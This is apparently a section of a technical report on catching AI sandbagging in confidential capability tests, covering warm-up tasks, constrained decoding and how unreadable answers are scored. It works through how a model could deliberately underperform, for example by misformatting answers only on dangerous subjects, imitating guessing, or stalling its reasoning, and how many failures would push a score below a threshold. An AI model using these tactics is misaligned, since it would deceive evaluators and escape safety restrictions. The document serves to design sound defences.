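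Warm-up tasks don't help when the subject of each question reveals whether it belongs to the capability test. A model that deliberately misformats only its answers about pathogens will still format its answers about lamps correctly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that a model's awareness of being tested may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people are probably not giving to models yet.

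The evaluator can respond by writing warm-up tasks on the dangerous subject. Each one looks like a real question about pathogens, but the prompt also includes the correct answer and asks the model to give it in the required format. The closest match would be the confidential questions themselves. The evaluator could ask each of them a second time inside the enclave, in a fresh conversation with the answer included. This would expose the answers to the evaluated party's software. That software can't send them out of the enclave directly, but a cautious evaluator might prefer public questions on the same subject.

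Together, the four sets of questions narrow down the cause. The table shows which explanations remain when the failure rate on the confidential questions is high:

| Neutral warm-up | Dangerous subject, answer supplied | Hard but harmless | Remaining explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | A faulty format, template or grader, or deliberate failure throughout |
| Low | Low | High | Difficulty, or deliberate failure on all hard questions |
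| Low | High | Low | Something about the subject, such as a half-hearted refusal, or deliberate failure on that subject |
| Low | Low | Low | Badly matched difficulty, or deliberate failure wherever a right answer would reveal a dangerous ability |

The last row is the most suspicious, but no row leaves deliberate failure as the only explanation.

### What clinical tests for feigned impairment can teach

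Psychologists have a similar problem when people could gain from appearing impaired, for instance by qualifying for a pension. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes one widely used check, the Test of Memory Malingering. The examiner shows the person 50 line drawings, then shows each one beside a new drawing and asks which the person has seen before. After a second round, a score below about 45 out of 50 raises suspicion. The test works because people who feign impairment tend to think that impaired people would fail it, when most impaired people pass.

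*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the Test of Memory Malingering* (Martin, Schroeder and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 articles. At the usual cutoffs, the later rounds of the test correctly cleared 96–98% of honest patients but caught only 46–56% of those who were feigning. The psychologists who use the test accept missing about half the feigners in order to accuse very few honest people.

Those error rates depend on who takes the test. Fernandes, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *To adjust or not to adjust*, gave it to 17 dementia patients, and a cutoff of 45 wrongly flagged 10 of them. Lowering the cutoff to 32 reduced this to one and still caught 93% of 29 healthy older people who had been asked to feign dementia. These results are probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the new cutoff using the same few people. But they show that a cutoff that is fair to most people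 can wrongly flag many people with a severe impairment. A small model that misformats most of its answers could be wrongly flagged for a similar reason, so each model needs its own baseline.

How to interpret a failed test also depends on how common feigning is. Roor, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population*, found that 16% of patients in ordinary clinical settings failed tests of this kind, and warn against interpreting a failure without such background rates. Suppose a test catches 50% of feigners and wrongly flags 3% of honest people. If 100 people in 1,000 are feigning, 50 of them fail along with 27 honest people, so about 65% of those who fail are feigning. If only 10 in 1,000 are feigning, the figure drops to about 14%. Nobody knows how many AI models sandbag, so reasonable evaluators could disagree widely about how likely it is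 that the same failed comparison reflects sandbagging.

A person who feigns memory loss gives himself away by failing an easy test, but a sandbagging model may well pass the easy items and fail the real questions. The two are comparable only if the model also deliberately fails the trivial items mixed into the test.

The mistaken belief is also harder to rely on. *The Effects of Aging, Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* points out that information about these clinical tests is now easy to find online, so motivated people can learn to avoid detection. A model may have seen the same information in training, along with papers about warm-up tasks.

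Finally, one especially strong sign of feigning in clinical tests is a score well below chance. When a question has two options, someone who scores well below 50% must usually know the right answers in order to avoid them. Unreadable answers can't provide this sign, because there is no rate at which a model would produce them by guessing. The small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* didn't show it either when the prompt simply told them to underperform. None of the 12 results, one for each model and subject, was significantly below chance, and the lowest was 15.6%, compared with 10% for guessing.

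### Voiding a run without accusing anyone

Clinicians don't have to prove that someone is feigning before they set a result aside. The *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* (2021) distinguishes between detecting invalid results and determining that a person is malingering, which requires judging that the person produced those results intentionally for some external benefit. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise recommends checking whether an AI model's pattern of responses is valid before interpreting its score.

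Two rival companies or governments could include warm-up tasks in their test agreement. Neither is likely to accept the other's judgement about its motives, but both could agree to let a program apply a rule to a few counts.

Before the test, the model completes 300 warm-up tasks in a separate session. If more than two outputs are unreadable, the parties fix the cause and repeat the session with new items. The model sees no confidential questions until it passes. This prevents a party from later using a general formatting problem as an excuse.

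The enclave then runs the 500 confidential questions mixed with 500 hard, harmless ones and another set of trivial warm-up tasks. A program compares the failure counts before it releases any score. If the confidential questions have too many failures relative to the harmless ones, or if failures start to appear on the warm-up tasks, the program withholds the score, marks the run void and reports the counts.

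The parties have to choose how often they will accept voiding an honest run. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their 10% rate a policy choice, since it determines how many ordinary models an auditor would re-examine unnecessarily. A rate of 1% seems better for a confidential test, because each repeat uses up secret questions. At that rate, an honest model would fail two runs in a row about once in 10,000 times if chance were the only cause of false alarms. But badly matched control questions would cause the same false alarm again, so someone should check the matching before the second run.

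The evaluator shouldn't have sole control over that matching. An evaluator who expected an unwelcome low score could choose control questions that were too easy, which would make the failures on the confidential test look excessive. A neutral organisation could select the questions instead, or the parties could agree on the reference models used to measure each question's difficulty.

The consequence of a void run matters most. If a model could be sold after two void runs, a party that wanted a low score would do just as well with no score. The agreement should therefore treat the model as untested and keep it under the same restrictions as models above the threshold until it completes a valid run. The restrictions should stay in place whether or not the evaluator believes the evaluated party's claim that its parser was at fault.

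## Constrained decoding: what it prevents and what it cannot

Constrained decoding prevents most unreadable answers, whereas failure counts and warm-up tasks can reveal them only after the model has written them. At each step of generation, the software blocks every token that would break a prescribed format. A model that has to answer with one of four letters therefore can't write anything else, though it can still write the wrong letter.

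### How masking works

The evaluator starts with a *grammar*, a set of rules that describes every acceptable answer. For the question about the lamps in 50 crates of 25, the grammar might require `\boxed{`, then one or more digits, then a closing brace. The software then repeats a short loop for each token, which Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, present as the outline of most such methods:

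1. *Check*: a program reads the answer so far and lists every token that could come next in an acceptable answer.
2. *Score*: the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability.
3. *Mask*: the program sets the probability of every unlisted token to zero.
4. *Renormalise*: the program divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. *Sample*: the program picks the next token, either at random according to these probabilities or by taking the likeliest.

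Right after `\boxed{`, the list of allowed tokens contains only digits. After a digit, it also contains the closing brace, and after the brace, it contains only the token that ends the output. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) points out that this requires no change to the model or the prompt.

In symbols, let *P*(*s*) be the probability that the model gives token *s* after the prompt, the reasoning and the answer so far. Let *Z* be the total probability of all the tokens that the grammar allows at that point. The masked probability is

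*P*ᴄ(*s*) = *P*(*s*) / *Z* if the grammar allows *s*, and 0 if it doesn't.

An answer usually takes several tokens, so its probability is a product of such terms. For an acceptable answer *Y* of *T* tokens,

*P*ᴄ(*Y*) = *P*(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ), where the last factor belongs to token *T*.

Suppose a model tends to avoid the box and gives the opening marker, treated here as a single token, a probability of 5%. After the marker, it gives 1250 followed by the closing brace a probability of 90%, and the other 10% goes to other numbers in the right form. Without masking, `\boxed{1250}` has a probability of 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. With masking, *Z* is 0.05 at the marker and 1 afterwards, so the probability is 0.045 / 0.05, or 90%.

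### Why an allowed answer can't become less likely

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, used this formula to prove that masking can't lower the probability of the right answer. Each *Z* is a sum of probabilities, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it never makes a number smaller. The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The prompt is the same with and without the mask.
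- The model has already written the same reasoning in both cases, and the mask applies only to the final answer.
- The grammar allows the right answer.
- At every step, at least one allowed token has a probability above zero. Otherwise *Z* would be zero and the program would have nothing to pick.
- Only one exact answer counts as right. The same answer in another form counts as wrong, even if a person would accept it.

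Masking raises the probability of the right answer if, at some step on the way to it, the mask removes a token the model might have picked. If the model already follows the format perfectly, masking changes nothing.

However, masking can raise the probability of a wrong answer more than that of the right one. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. Generating many sequences and discarding the invalid ones would leave 001, 010 and 100 with about a third each. Masking instead gives 100 a probability of a half and the others a quarter each, because a first digit of 1 forces the other two to be 0, while a first digit of 0 leaves two valid sequences to split the other half.

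If 001 is the right answer, masking has doubled its probability from an eighth to a quarter, which agrees with the proof. But it has quadrupled the probability of 100. This uneven scaling can't happen when the answer is a single letter, because there is only one step.

### Two models at the answer slot

Suppose two models answer a four-option question, and the grammar allows only the four letters. Each model puts 90% of its probability on text other than those letters.

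| Model | Off-format text | Right letter | Three wrong letters together | Right letter after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the format | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Avoids the right answer too | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

*Z* is 0.10 for both models, so masking makes every letter ten times as likely. The probability of the right letter rises from 7% to 70% for the model that only avoids the format, and from 1% to 10% for the model that also avoids the right answer.

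Suppose the two models behaved this way on all 500 questions of a test. Without the mask, each would leave about 450 answers unreadable, so their parse-failure rates would look the same. With the mask, one would score about 350 and the other about 50. If the software always took the most likely letter instead of sampling, the scores would be 500 and 0.

Masking therefore restores a suppressed format but doesn't recover a suppressed answer, because it leaves the odds between the letters unchanged, at 7 to 3 in favour of the right letter for one model and 9 to 1 against it for the other. The second model's score of 50 would still look unusual, because guessing would earn about 125. But if that model spread its remaining 10% evenly over the four letters, it would score about 125 after masking, and the evaluator couldn't distinguish it from a model that was guessing.

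Nobody knows which of these two a real sandbagging model would resemble. The masking experiments described below all used models that nobody had asked to underperform, so they measure how masking affects honest models.

### What masking does to honest models

Tam and colleagues found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that models reasoned less accurately in a strict format than in free text. Many later researchers blamed masking, but newer experiments mostly point to the prompt.

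Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for answers in four formats, among them JSON and XML, another notation for structured data. These are the averages:

| Condition | Outputs in valid format | Correct answers |
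|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer | no format required | 61.5% |
| Prompt asks for a format | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Prompt asks for a format and masking enforces it | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for the format lowered scores by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues also compared the results question by question. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it without masking.

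Masking made many more outputs valid without raising accuracy because the scoring used fallback extraction. When Lee and colleagues' program couldn't parse an output, it searched the text for the answer with a simpler rule. For the mathematics problems, they used a second model as a judge because fixed rules kept missing correct answers buried in formatting. Right answers in the wrong format were therefore still marked correct, which left few lost marks to recover through masking.

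A confidential test with a strict grader would give invalidly formatted outputs zero. If the validly formatted outputs were right as often as the others, the models would have scored about 32% without masking (0.557 × 0.573) and about 51% with it (0.922 × 0.557). This rough estimate from averages suggests that masking can look useless under one grader and very valuable under another.

Nguyen and colleagues did use strict scoring. They told models to put their reasoning and answer to GSM8K school problems in JSON, and counted anything they couldn't parse as wrong:

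| Model | Parsed without mask | Parsed with mask | Correct without mask | Correct with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 0.2% | 100% | 0% | 86.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 58.7% | 99.9% | 42.1% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 99.8% | 56.7% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 99.8% | 85.3% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.2% | 98.2% | 91.2% | 91.9% |

The models whose answers were hardest to read gained the most. Gemma2-9B could already do the arithmetic, since it scored 82.9% without any mask when the prompt let it reason in ordinary text and then add a short JSON answer. It resembles the hypothetical model that avoids the format, but nothing suggests it did so on purpose.

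The accuracy figures with the mask partly reflect a second kind of rule, which Nguyen and colleagues call a validity constraint. On GSM8K, this rule limited the answer to a non-negative whole number. On another task, joining the last letters of four names, enforcing JSON alone raised Gemma2-9B's accuracy from 0% to 35.8%, and also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 43.8%.

Evaluators should be careful with such rules, because they can do part of the task for the model. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", and the four-letter rule turned this into "oyaa". Limiting a multiple-choice answer to A, B, C or D is harmless because the question already gives the options, but a rule about the length of a secret answer would give the model information that the question doesn't contain. Using one grammar for all questions of the same type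 is safest.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a comparison closer to the conditions of their proof. A second model extracted the final answer from completed reasoning, with and without a mask on the extracted answer. Nearly all of the answers were readable without the mask, and masking raised accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.6 to 3.1 points across nine sets of reasoning, each from a different model.

The two studies therefore disagree less than it seems from their headline numbers. Both attribute most of the harm from strict formats to the prompt, and in both, masking makes far more answers readable. The slight loss that Lee and colleagues measured doesn't contradict the proof, because their mask covered the reasoning as well as the answer, and their lenient grader accepted answers that the grammar had ruled out.

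### When the mask itself lowers the score

Masking can sharply lower an honest model's score. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 88.9% of the mathematics problems when answering in free form. Asking for XML lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points. When OpenAI's service also enforced the XML grammar, accuracy fell to 29.5%. The outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

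Enforcing JSON did no such damage, and the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same enforced XML prompt. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI trained the newer model to produce structured output mainly in JSON, and that this training didn't carry over to other grammars.

A placeholder inside the right tags can satisfy the XML grammar, so a count of parse failures might miss the problem. An evaluator who saw only the score would conclude that GPT-5.4-nano was bad at mathematics. The parties should therefore try the decoding mask on public questions first and choose a format that the model handles well.

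### Where the constraint should start

A grammar that allows only a final answer, and applies from the first token, prevents the model from writing out its reasoning before it answers. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explains why this limits the problems a model can solve. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model gets one token's worth of computation. Under a widely held but unproven assumption in complexity theory, it then cannot solve some problems that it could solve by writing out its steps, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

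Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that a model forced to answer directly in JSON got the equation 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 wrong. It wrote 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1. When the model could write a free draft first, it correctly answered 14.

Reddy and colleagues trace the problem to low values of *Z*, which they call the "feasible mass". A model that would normally begin with ordinary words gives JSON's opening brace very little probability. The mask forces the brace anyway, then the field name and punctuation, and the model has to continue from text it would almost never have written. They measure the distortion at each step as log(1/*Z*), which is zero when *Z* is 1 and about 2.3 when *Z* is 0.1. A draft that already contains the answer makes the required symbols more likely, which raises *Z* and reduces the distortion.

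Reddy and colleagues compared masked answers with and without a draft written first. On GSM8K, the draft raised a one-billion-parameter model's share of correct, valid answers from 15.2% to 39.0%. This is compatible with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, because that proof compares masked and unmasked answers after the same reasoning.

The mask should therefore start only when the model has finished reasoning, so the software needs a signal for that moment. In CRANE, the signal is an opening delimiter that the model is told to write before each formula. This worked well for models that followed the instruction. On word problems with symbols in place of numbers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38% with CRANE, compared with 29% both with a mask from the start and with no mask. However, a model can keep the mask from starting by leaving out the delimiter.

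Nguyen and colleagues use a signal better suited to testing a model that may be sandbagging. Their mask starts when the model tries to end its output, and the software then requires an answer in the prescribed form. A separate setting limits how many tokens the model can write before that. The model must eventually either try to end its output or reach the limit, so it has much less control over whether the mask starts.

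Some models can also skip their reasoning and answer directly. In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) point out that a mask applied only after the reasoning ends would then leave the whole answer unconstrained. Their design requires the first token to either open the reasoning or begin a valid answer.

### Reasoning that never ends

Masking guarantees a valid answer only if the model finishes, a condition *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states explicitly in its proof. Honest models nearly always finish. Štulc and Drchal had six models copy texts and mark passages in them under a mask, and only 56 of 255,312 outputs failed. In those 56 cases, the model either never closed its reasoning or ran out of its 18,000 tokens. The failures were concentrated in long inputs, and in the worst setup up to 5.5% of outputs never got past the reasoning.

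A sandbagging model could fail this way far more often. The software can prevent this by reserving enough tokens for the answer, closing the reasoning when it reaches the cap, and opening the answer field. This ensures that there is an answer to mark, but if the model has filled its reasoning with irrelevant text instead of working on the problem, that answer may be little better than a guess.

The token cap also has to be high enough for a model to complete an honest attempt. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that a limit of 1,024 tokens cut Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy from 72.23% to 53.48%. The model kept using about a thousand tokens instead of adapting to the limit.

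Models usually keep reasoning after they have settled on an answer. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes an experiment that read out a model's current answer at regular points in its thinking, with a total budget of 32,000 tokens. The model settled on its final answer before the end in 83–88% of cases, and within the first 36% of the thinking in half of cases. Forcing an answer at a generous token cap should therefore lower an honest model's score only slightly.

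The parties can run the model on public questions of similar difficulty and set the length cap so that almost none of its outputs reach it. If many outputs reach the cap in the confidential test, the count of truncated reasoning will show this.

### Empty answers and excluded answers

An answer can satisfy a grammar and still contain nothing useful. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks that required structured output. With masking, every output had a valid structure, but one model, asked to send an email, wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the message. The automatic scorer gave this output a perfect score because it checked only that the message field existed.

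The same gap exists in any grammar that accepts arbitrary text, including an empty string, as an answer. A tighter grammar that requires at least one digit in the box closes the gap by forcing the model to give a number. But that number may be wrong, in which case the evaluator has replaced a parse failure that a program can count with a wrong answer that looks like ignorance.

An evaluator can still count format failures by using the mask only as a backup. The model first writes its full answer freely, and the ordinary grader tries to read it. If the grader can read it, that answer is final. Otherwise, the software opens a masked answer field and asks for the answer again. The enclave then releases the score, how many answers needed the mask, and how many of those were correct.

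If 120 of the 500 answers need the mask and 110 of those are right, the model evidently knew the material, and its score now includes those 110 answers. If only 10 are right, the model might have found those questions too hard, or it might be deliberately answering wrongly as well as breaking the format. Each extra total reveals at most about nine bits. This design also protects honest models from the kind of collapse seen in GPT-5.4-nano, because readable answers never pass through the mask.

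A badly written grammar can exclude the right answer. A grammar that allows only digits, for example, makes it impossible to answer −2 or 3/4. If 50 of 500 questions have such answers, the model loses all 50 marks however capable it is. The evaluator can easily catch this before the test by checking that the grammar accepts every answer in the key.

Differences between the grammar and the grader are easier to overlook. Nguyen and colleagues found that models often wrapped correct JSON in a code fence, the row of backticks that sets off code in a chat window. Many programs accept fenced JSON, but the grammar in that experiment did not. If the evaluator wants to count fenced answers as correct, the grammar has to allow them too. Otherwise the mask could steer a model away from an answer the grader would have accepted, and the proof that masking does no harm would no longer apply.

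### Who runs the decoder

Constrained decoding applies its mask after the model computes probabilities and before each token is chosen. Banerjee et al. and Štulc and Drchal both note that their methods therefore can't run through a service that returns only text. In a confidential test, the serving software normally handles this step, and the evaluated party supplies that software.

If the evaluated party supplies the masking code, it can control every answer, because that code picks the tokens. The code could output correctly formatted wrong answers even when the model would have answered correctly. A mask supplied by the evaluated party is therefore weak evidence that the score is sound, unless the evaluator can read the code and attestation confirms that the same code ran. The evaluator needs the same checks to trust a claim that masking was switched on.

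An unintentional mistake in the decoder can also lower a model's score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on GSM8K problems with answers in JSON. The model scored 41.5% without a mask, 30.8% with a naively built mask, and 41.8% with a carefully built one.

The naive mask went wrong because tokens don't line up with the parts of a grammar. A model may normally write a space and a quotation mark as one token. If the mask allows only tokens that match a single part of the grammar, it blocks that token, and the model has to write the same text as a sequence of tokens it rarely uses. The output is still valid JSON, but its content has more mistakes. A party that used such a mask could score more than ten points lower with no parse failures.

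It is better for the evaluator or a neutral organisation to supply the mask as open-source code. Suitable programs already exist, and they are fast. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar slowed most of the models by 1.6–3.7%, and Outlines slowed four of the five by 9–13%. The model's probabilities can stay inside the enclave, so the evaluated party doesn't have to reveal them.

The party's engine would still calculate the token probabilities and pass them to the mask. A hidden routine between the two could change the probabilities on the way, so the evaluator has to inspect that code. If the party insists on redacting it, supplying a trustworthy mask doesn't solve the problem.

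An evaluator can catch some faults in the mask without reviewing any code by testing it on public questions. Banerjee and colleagues call a decoder sound if it leaves unchanged any output that already fits the grammar. To check this, the evaluator can turn off random sampling and run the same questions with and without the mask. Answers that were valid without the mask should be the same with it. Small numerical differences between runs might change a few, but if many change, something is wrong with the mask.

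The same runs show whether masking lowers the model's accuracy. If it does, the parties should change the format or leave the mask off. Otherwise the evaluated party could blame the mask for a low score on the secret questions, and given the GPT-5.4-nano result, the evaluator couldn't easily dismiss that explanation.

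## Recovering and scoring answers the grader cannot read

Some outputs will still reach the grader in a form it can't parse. The parties may have left the decoding mask off because it hurt the model's accuracy, or may use it only as a backup. The evaluator has to decide how hard the program should search an unreadable output for an answer, and what score to give if it finds none.

A method used inside an enclave to search transcripts for answers has to be repeatable and open to inspection by both parties, like the grader. It should also never supply an answer the model didn't give, because nobody outside will read the transcript and catch the error.

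### Layered extraction rules

The method that uses the fewest resources is a list of rules that the grader tries in order, strictest first. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* used such a grader to test 53 models on basic arithmetic. The grader looks first for a boxed answer, then for a phrase such as "The answer is", then for code blocks or other formatted text, and finally applies task-specific rules of thumb. The researchers developed these rules from more than 5,000 responses and report a success rate of 98.7%. At that rate, the grader would fail to read six or seven outputs in a 500-question test.

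Such rules suit an enclave well, and most of the risk lies in the last layer, which takes the last number in the output. If an output on the lamp question stops at "50 crates × 25 lamps =", this rule returns 25 and hides the parse failure. The arithmetic grader would probably catch this case, because it also checks that the extracted answer doesn't just echo the question. Still, leaving out the last-number rule and letting the output fail is safer.

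The rules must also allow for different ways of writing numbers. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the same 250 school maths problems in English and ten other languages. A widely used grader for this test deletes commas and treats a full stop as a decimal point, so it would read 1.250, a French way of writing 1,250, as 1.25. Adapting the rule to French raised GPT-5's French accuracy from 80% to about 90%, and correcting faulty questions brought it to 98.4%.

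*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual multiple-choice benchmark, started with a strict rule that accepted only a letter inside a prescribed tag. Its researchers added looser rules after seeing how models replied, and calculate both strict and loose scores. In a confidential test, it is too late to loosen the rules once the outputs exist, so the parties should develop looser rules on public questions beforehand.

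*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) records which method produced each verdict, which keeps strict scores separate from rescued ones.

### Asking the model to restate its answer

The program can also show the model its own output and ask for just the final answer in the required form. Nowak and colleagues mention a similar two-pass scheme for multiple-choice tests, in which the model reasons first and then gives the option's letter. This step could recover an answer like "about 1.25 thousand", which a simple rule misreads, or one where the model's working is correct but the answer box is empty. It needs no second model, and with random sampling turned off it is about as repeatable as the original test.

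However, the model that broke the format is also the one repairing it, so a sandbagging model can break the format again or restate a different answer. Masking the second reply prevents the first problem. To detect the second, the program can check whether each restated answer appears in the original output, and report how many don't. A missing answer doesn't prove that the model changed it, since a model could faithfully restate "about 1.25 thousand" as 1250, but a large number of missing answers would be a reason to look closer.

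### A second model that only reformats

A different model can rewrite answers into a form the grader can read. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) used GPT-4o in *LogicSkills*, a test of formal logic, to put models' responses into a standard form before a program checked them. The tested models could therefore write "and" as either ∧ or & without losing marks.

To estimate how often extraction went wrong, the researchers sampled 100 cases and asked GPT-4o whether each extracted answer was faithful to the response. It flagged five. A person reviewed those five and ten others and found one clear error, in which the extractor missed that the tested model had revised part of its answer midway. Another case was ambiguous, so the researchers put the accuracy at 98–99%.

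That is encouraging, but the sample is small. One error in 100 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. No person checked 85 of the cases, and the same model that did the extracting had screened them.

A reformatting model can also invent answers. If the tested model's output stops at "50 crates × 25 lamps =", a capable reformatting model might finish the calculation and return 1250. The evaluator can reduce this risk by withholding the question and requiring the reformatting model to copy the answer word for word from the output. A program then checks that the copied text appears there, which rules out invented text, though the reformatting model could still copy the wrong number. Because the answer is copied exactly, a fixed rule would also have to convert "1.25 thousand" to 1250.

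The reformatting model shouldn't see the answer key either. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, a fallback judge decides whether an unparseable reply indicates the correct letter. A judge that knows which letter is correct might read that letter into a vague reply.

GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers, so using it would send the transcripts out of the enclave. The parties would need to load an open model inside the enclave. Attestation can confirm the model's weights, but nobody can tell from the weights how the model will treat a strange output, so the parties can only test it on many public examples.

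### A small trained grader

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues skip extraction. Their grader, BERT-as-a-Judge, takes the question, the stored answer and the tested model's whole output. It is an encoder, a type of language model that reads text in both directions. Here it returns only a number, so it can misjudge an answer but can't write one of its own. The number, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that the output is correct, and anything above 0.5 counts as right.

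The researchers fine-tuned EuroBERT, a public encoder with 210 million parameters, on about a million outputs that a much larger model had labelled right or wrong. Training took about 20 hours of GPU time. A tenth of the data was enough for multiple-choice and mathematics questions.

They then compared three ways of marking with the larger model's labels. The figures are percentages of verdicts that agreed:

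| Type of question | Extraction rule | Trained grader | Rule first, trained grader only after a parse failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 97.7 | 90.5 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 73.0 | 89.2 | 75.2 |
| Mathematics | 87.3 | 93.9 | 89.9 |

The trained grader was clearly better than the rule, but using it only as a fallback recovered less than half of the gain. Most of the rule's mistakes came after it had extracted an answer, as with "B) Paris", and the fallback runs only when the rule extracts nothing. That still gives evaluators what they need against format failures, and better normalisation can deal with the mistakes made after extraction.

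A 6% error rate on mathematics is too high for the main grader when a model is near a threshold, because it could make about 30 marks in 500 wrong. If the same grader were used only as a fallback for 50 unreadable outputs, it would get about three wrong. Its error rate on those outputs may be higher than average, though, because they are unusual.

The grader is small enough to mark an answer in about 0.2 seconds on a laptop processor, so all 500 would take under two minutes. Its weights are public, and its accuracy barely changed when the researchers moved the 0.5 cutoff. Like a reformatting model, it has no rules that anyone can read. The experiments used ordinary outputs, mostly in English, so they don't show how it handles text that a model wrote to mislead it.

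A confidential test should apply layered rules first because they are the easiest to agree on. A small trained grader seems the better choice for answers the rules can't parse, and the enclave can report how many answers the grader accepted.

### Choosing a mark for the rest

No search can recover an answer that the output doesn't contain. Rabern and colleagues give an example in which nobody was trying to lower a score. They trained a small Llama model on two logic tasks, then tested it on a third, in which it had to choose which of six conclusions followed from some premises. After the training, the model often copied out the options or repeated the same steps until the output ended. The share of its responses that contained a choice fell from 97.3% to 61.0%, and the extractor correctly returned "Indeterminate" for the rest. The model's score fell from 36.7% to 21.3%, but its accuracy on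 responses that contained a choice hardly changed.

Benchmarks differ in how they score unreadable answers. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) counts completed replies without a readable option as wrong in its ordinary accuracy score. *SleuthBench* (2026) also counts empty answers and GPT runs that hit a limit as wrong, but it accepts a correct answer that includes an unrequested explanation. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* excludes answers its judge can't resolve and reports how many it excluded.

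Whether unreadable answers are dropped or marked wrong usually makes little difference when models aren't trying to score low. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, drops unparseable replies and doesn't rerun them. Marking them wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, no score changed by more than 1.3 points when only questions for which all 17 models returned text were counted.

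The scoring rule makes a large difference when failures are deliberate. The hypothetical model can answer 400 of 500 questions. The table shows how many format failures it needs under each rule to score below 60%, assuming it places them only on questions it could answer. The last column shows how each rule affects an honest model that would get 56% right with perfect formatting but makes 50 format errors spread evenly over the test.

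| Rule for an unreadable answer | Failures the 80% model needs | Score of the honest 56% model |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 101 | 50.4% |
| Guess at random among four options | about 134 | about 52.9% |
| Rerun once, then count as wrong | 101, each failing twice | 56% if every rerun is readable |
| Drop from the total | 251 | 56% |
| Count as right | no number is enough | 60.4% |

#### Dropping unreadable answers

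When the grader drops *k* answers that would have been right, the score is

(400 − *k*) / (500 − *k*)

When format failures are dropped from the score, each one removes a right answer and also shortens the test. After *k* = 250 failures, the model has 150 right answers out of the remaining 250, which is exactly 60%, so it needs one more failure to fall below the threshold. Dropping failures instead of counting them as wrong multiplies the number required by 1 / (1 − *T*), where *T* is the threshold.

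That factor is 2.5 at a threshold of 60%, but only 1.25 at 20%. Dropping unreadable answers therefore gives little protection on a very hard test where even a low score is worrying. It also forces fewer extra failures when the model's true ability is close to the threshold. To fall below 60%, a model with a true ability of 62% needs 11 failures if they count as wrong and 26 if the grader drops them.

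Dropping unreadable answers is fair to the honest model in the table because its format failures are spread evenly across questions it can and can't answer. If they fell mostly on questions it couldn't answer, dropping them would make the model look better than it is.

#### Guessing and rerunning

Nowak and colleagues describe choosing an option at random as the standard fallback in multiple-choice tests. A fixed random seed would make the choice repeatable. But this method adds luck to the score, still lets deliberate failures lower the score, and doesn't work for questions without options. There is little reason to use it in a confidential test.

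Rerunning failed items helps more with accidental failures than with deliberate ones. If a model fails on 2% of outputs at random, a second attempt should reduce ten failures in 500 to nearly zero. With random sampling turned off, the model will usually write the same thing again, so the program has to change something, such as adding a reminder of the format or raising the length limit. A sandbagging model can fail both times. The failures that remain after a rerun are therefore more informative about sandbagging, but the evaluator still has to score them.

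#### Counting unreadable answers as right

If every unreadable answer counts as correct, a model can't lower its score by breaking the format, and breaking it on questions it would have got wrong raises the score. This rule bases the decision on the upper limit of the score, which an evaluator can calculate from the parse-failure count.

### METR's rule for formatting failures

Counting failures as right sounds extreme, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed something close to it in 2024. METR's *autonomy evals guide* includes guidelines on elicitation that divide failures into three types:

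- *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that works across tasks and say little about underlying ability. They include bugs, refusals and failure to follow simple formatting.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix. Examples are missing expert knowledge and mistakes in reasoning about a difficult technical idea.
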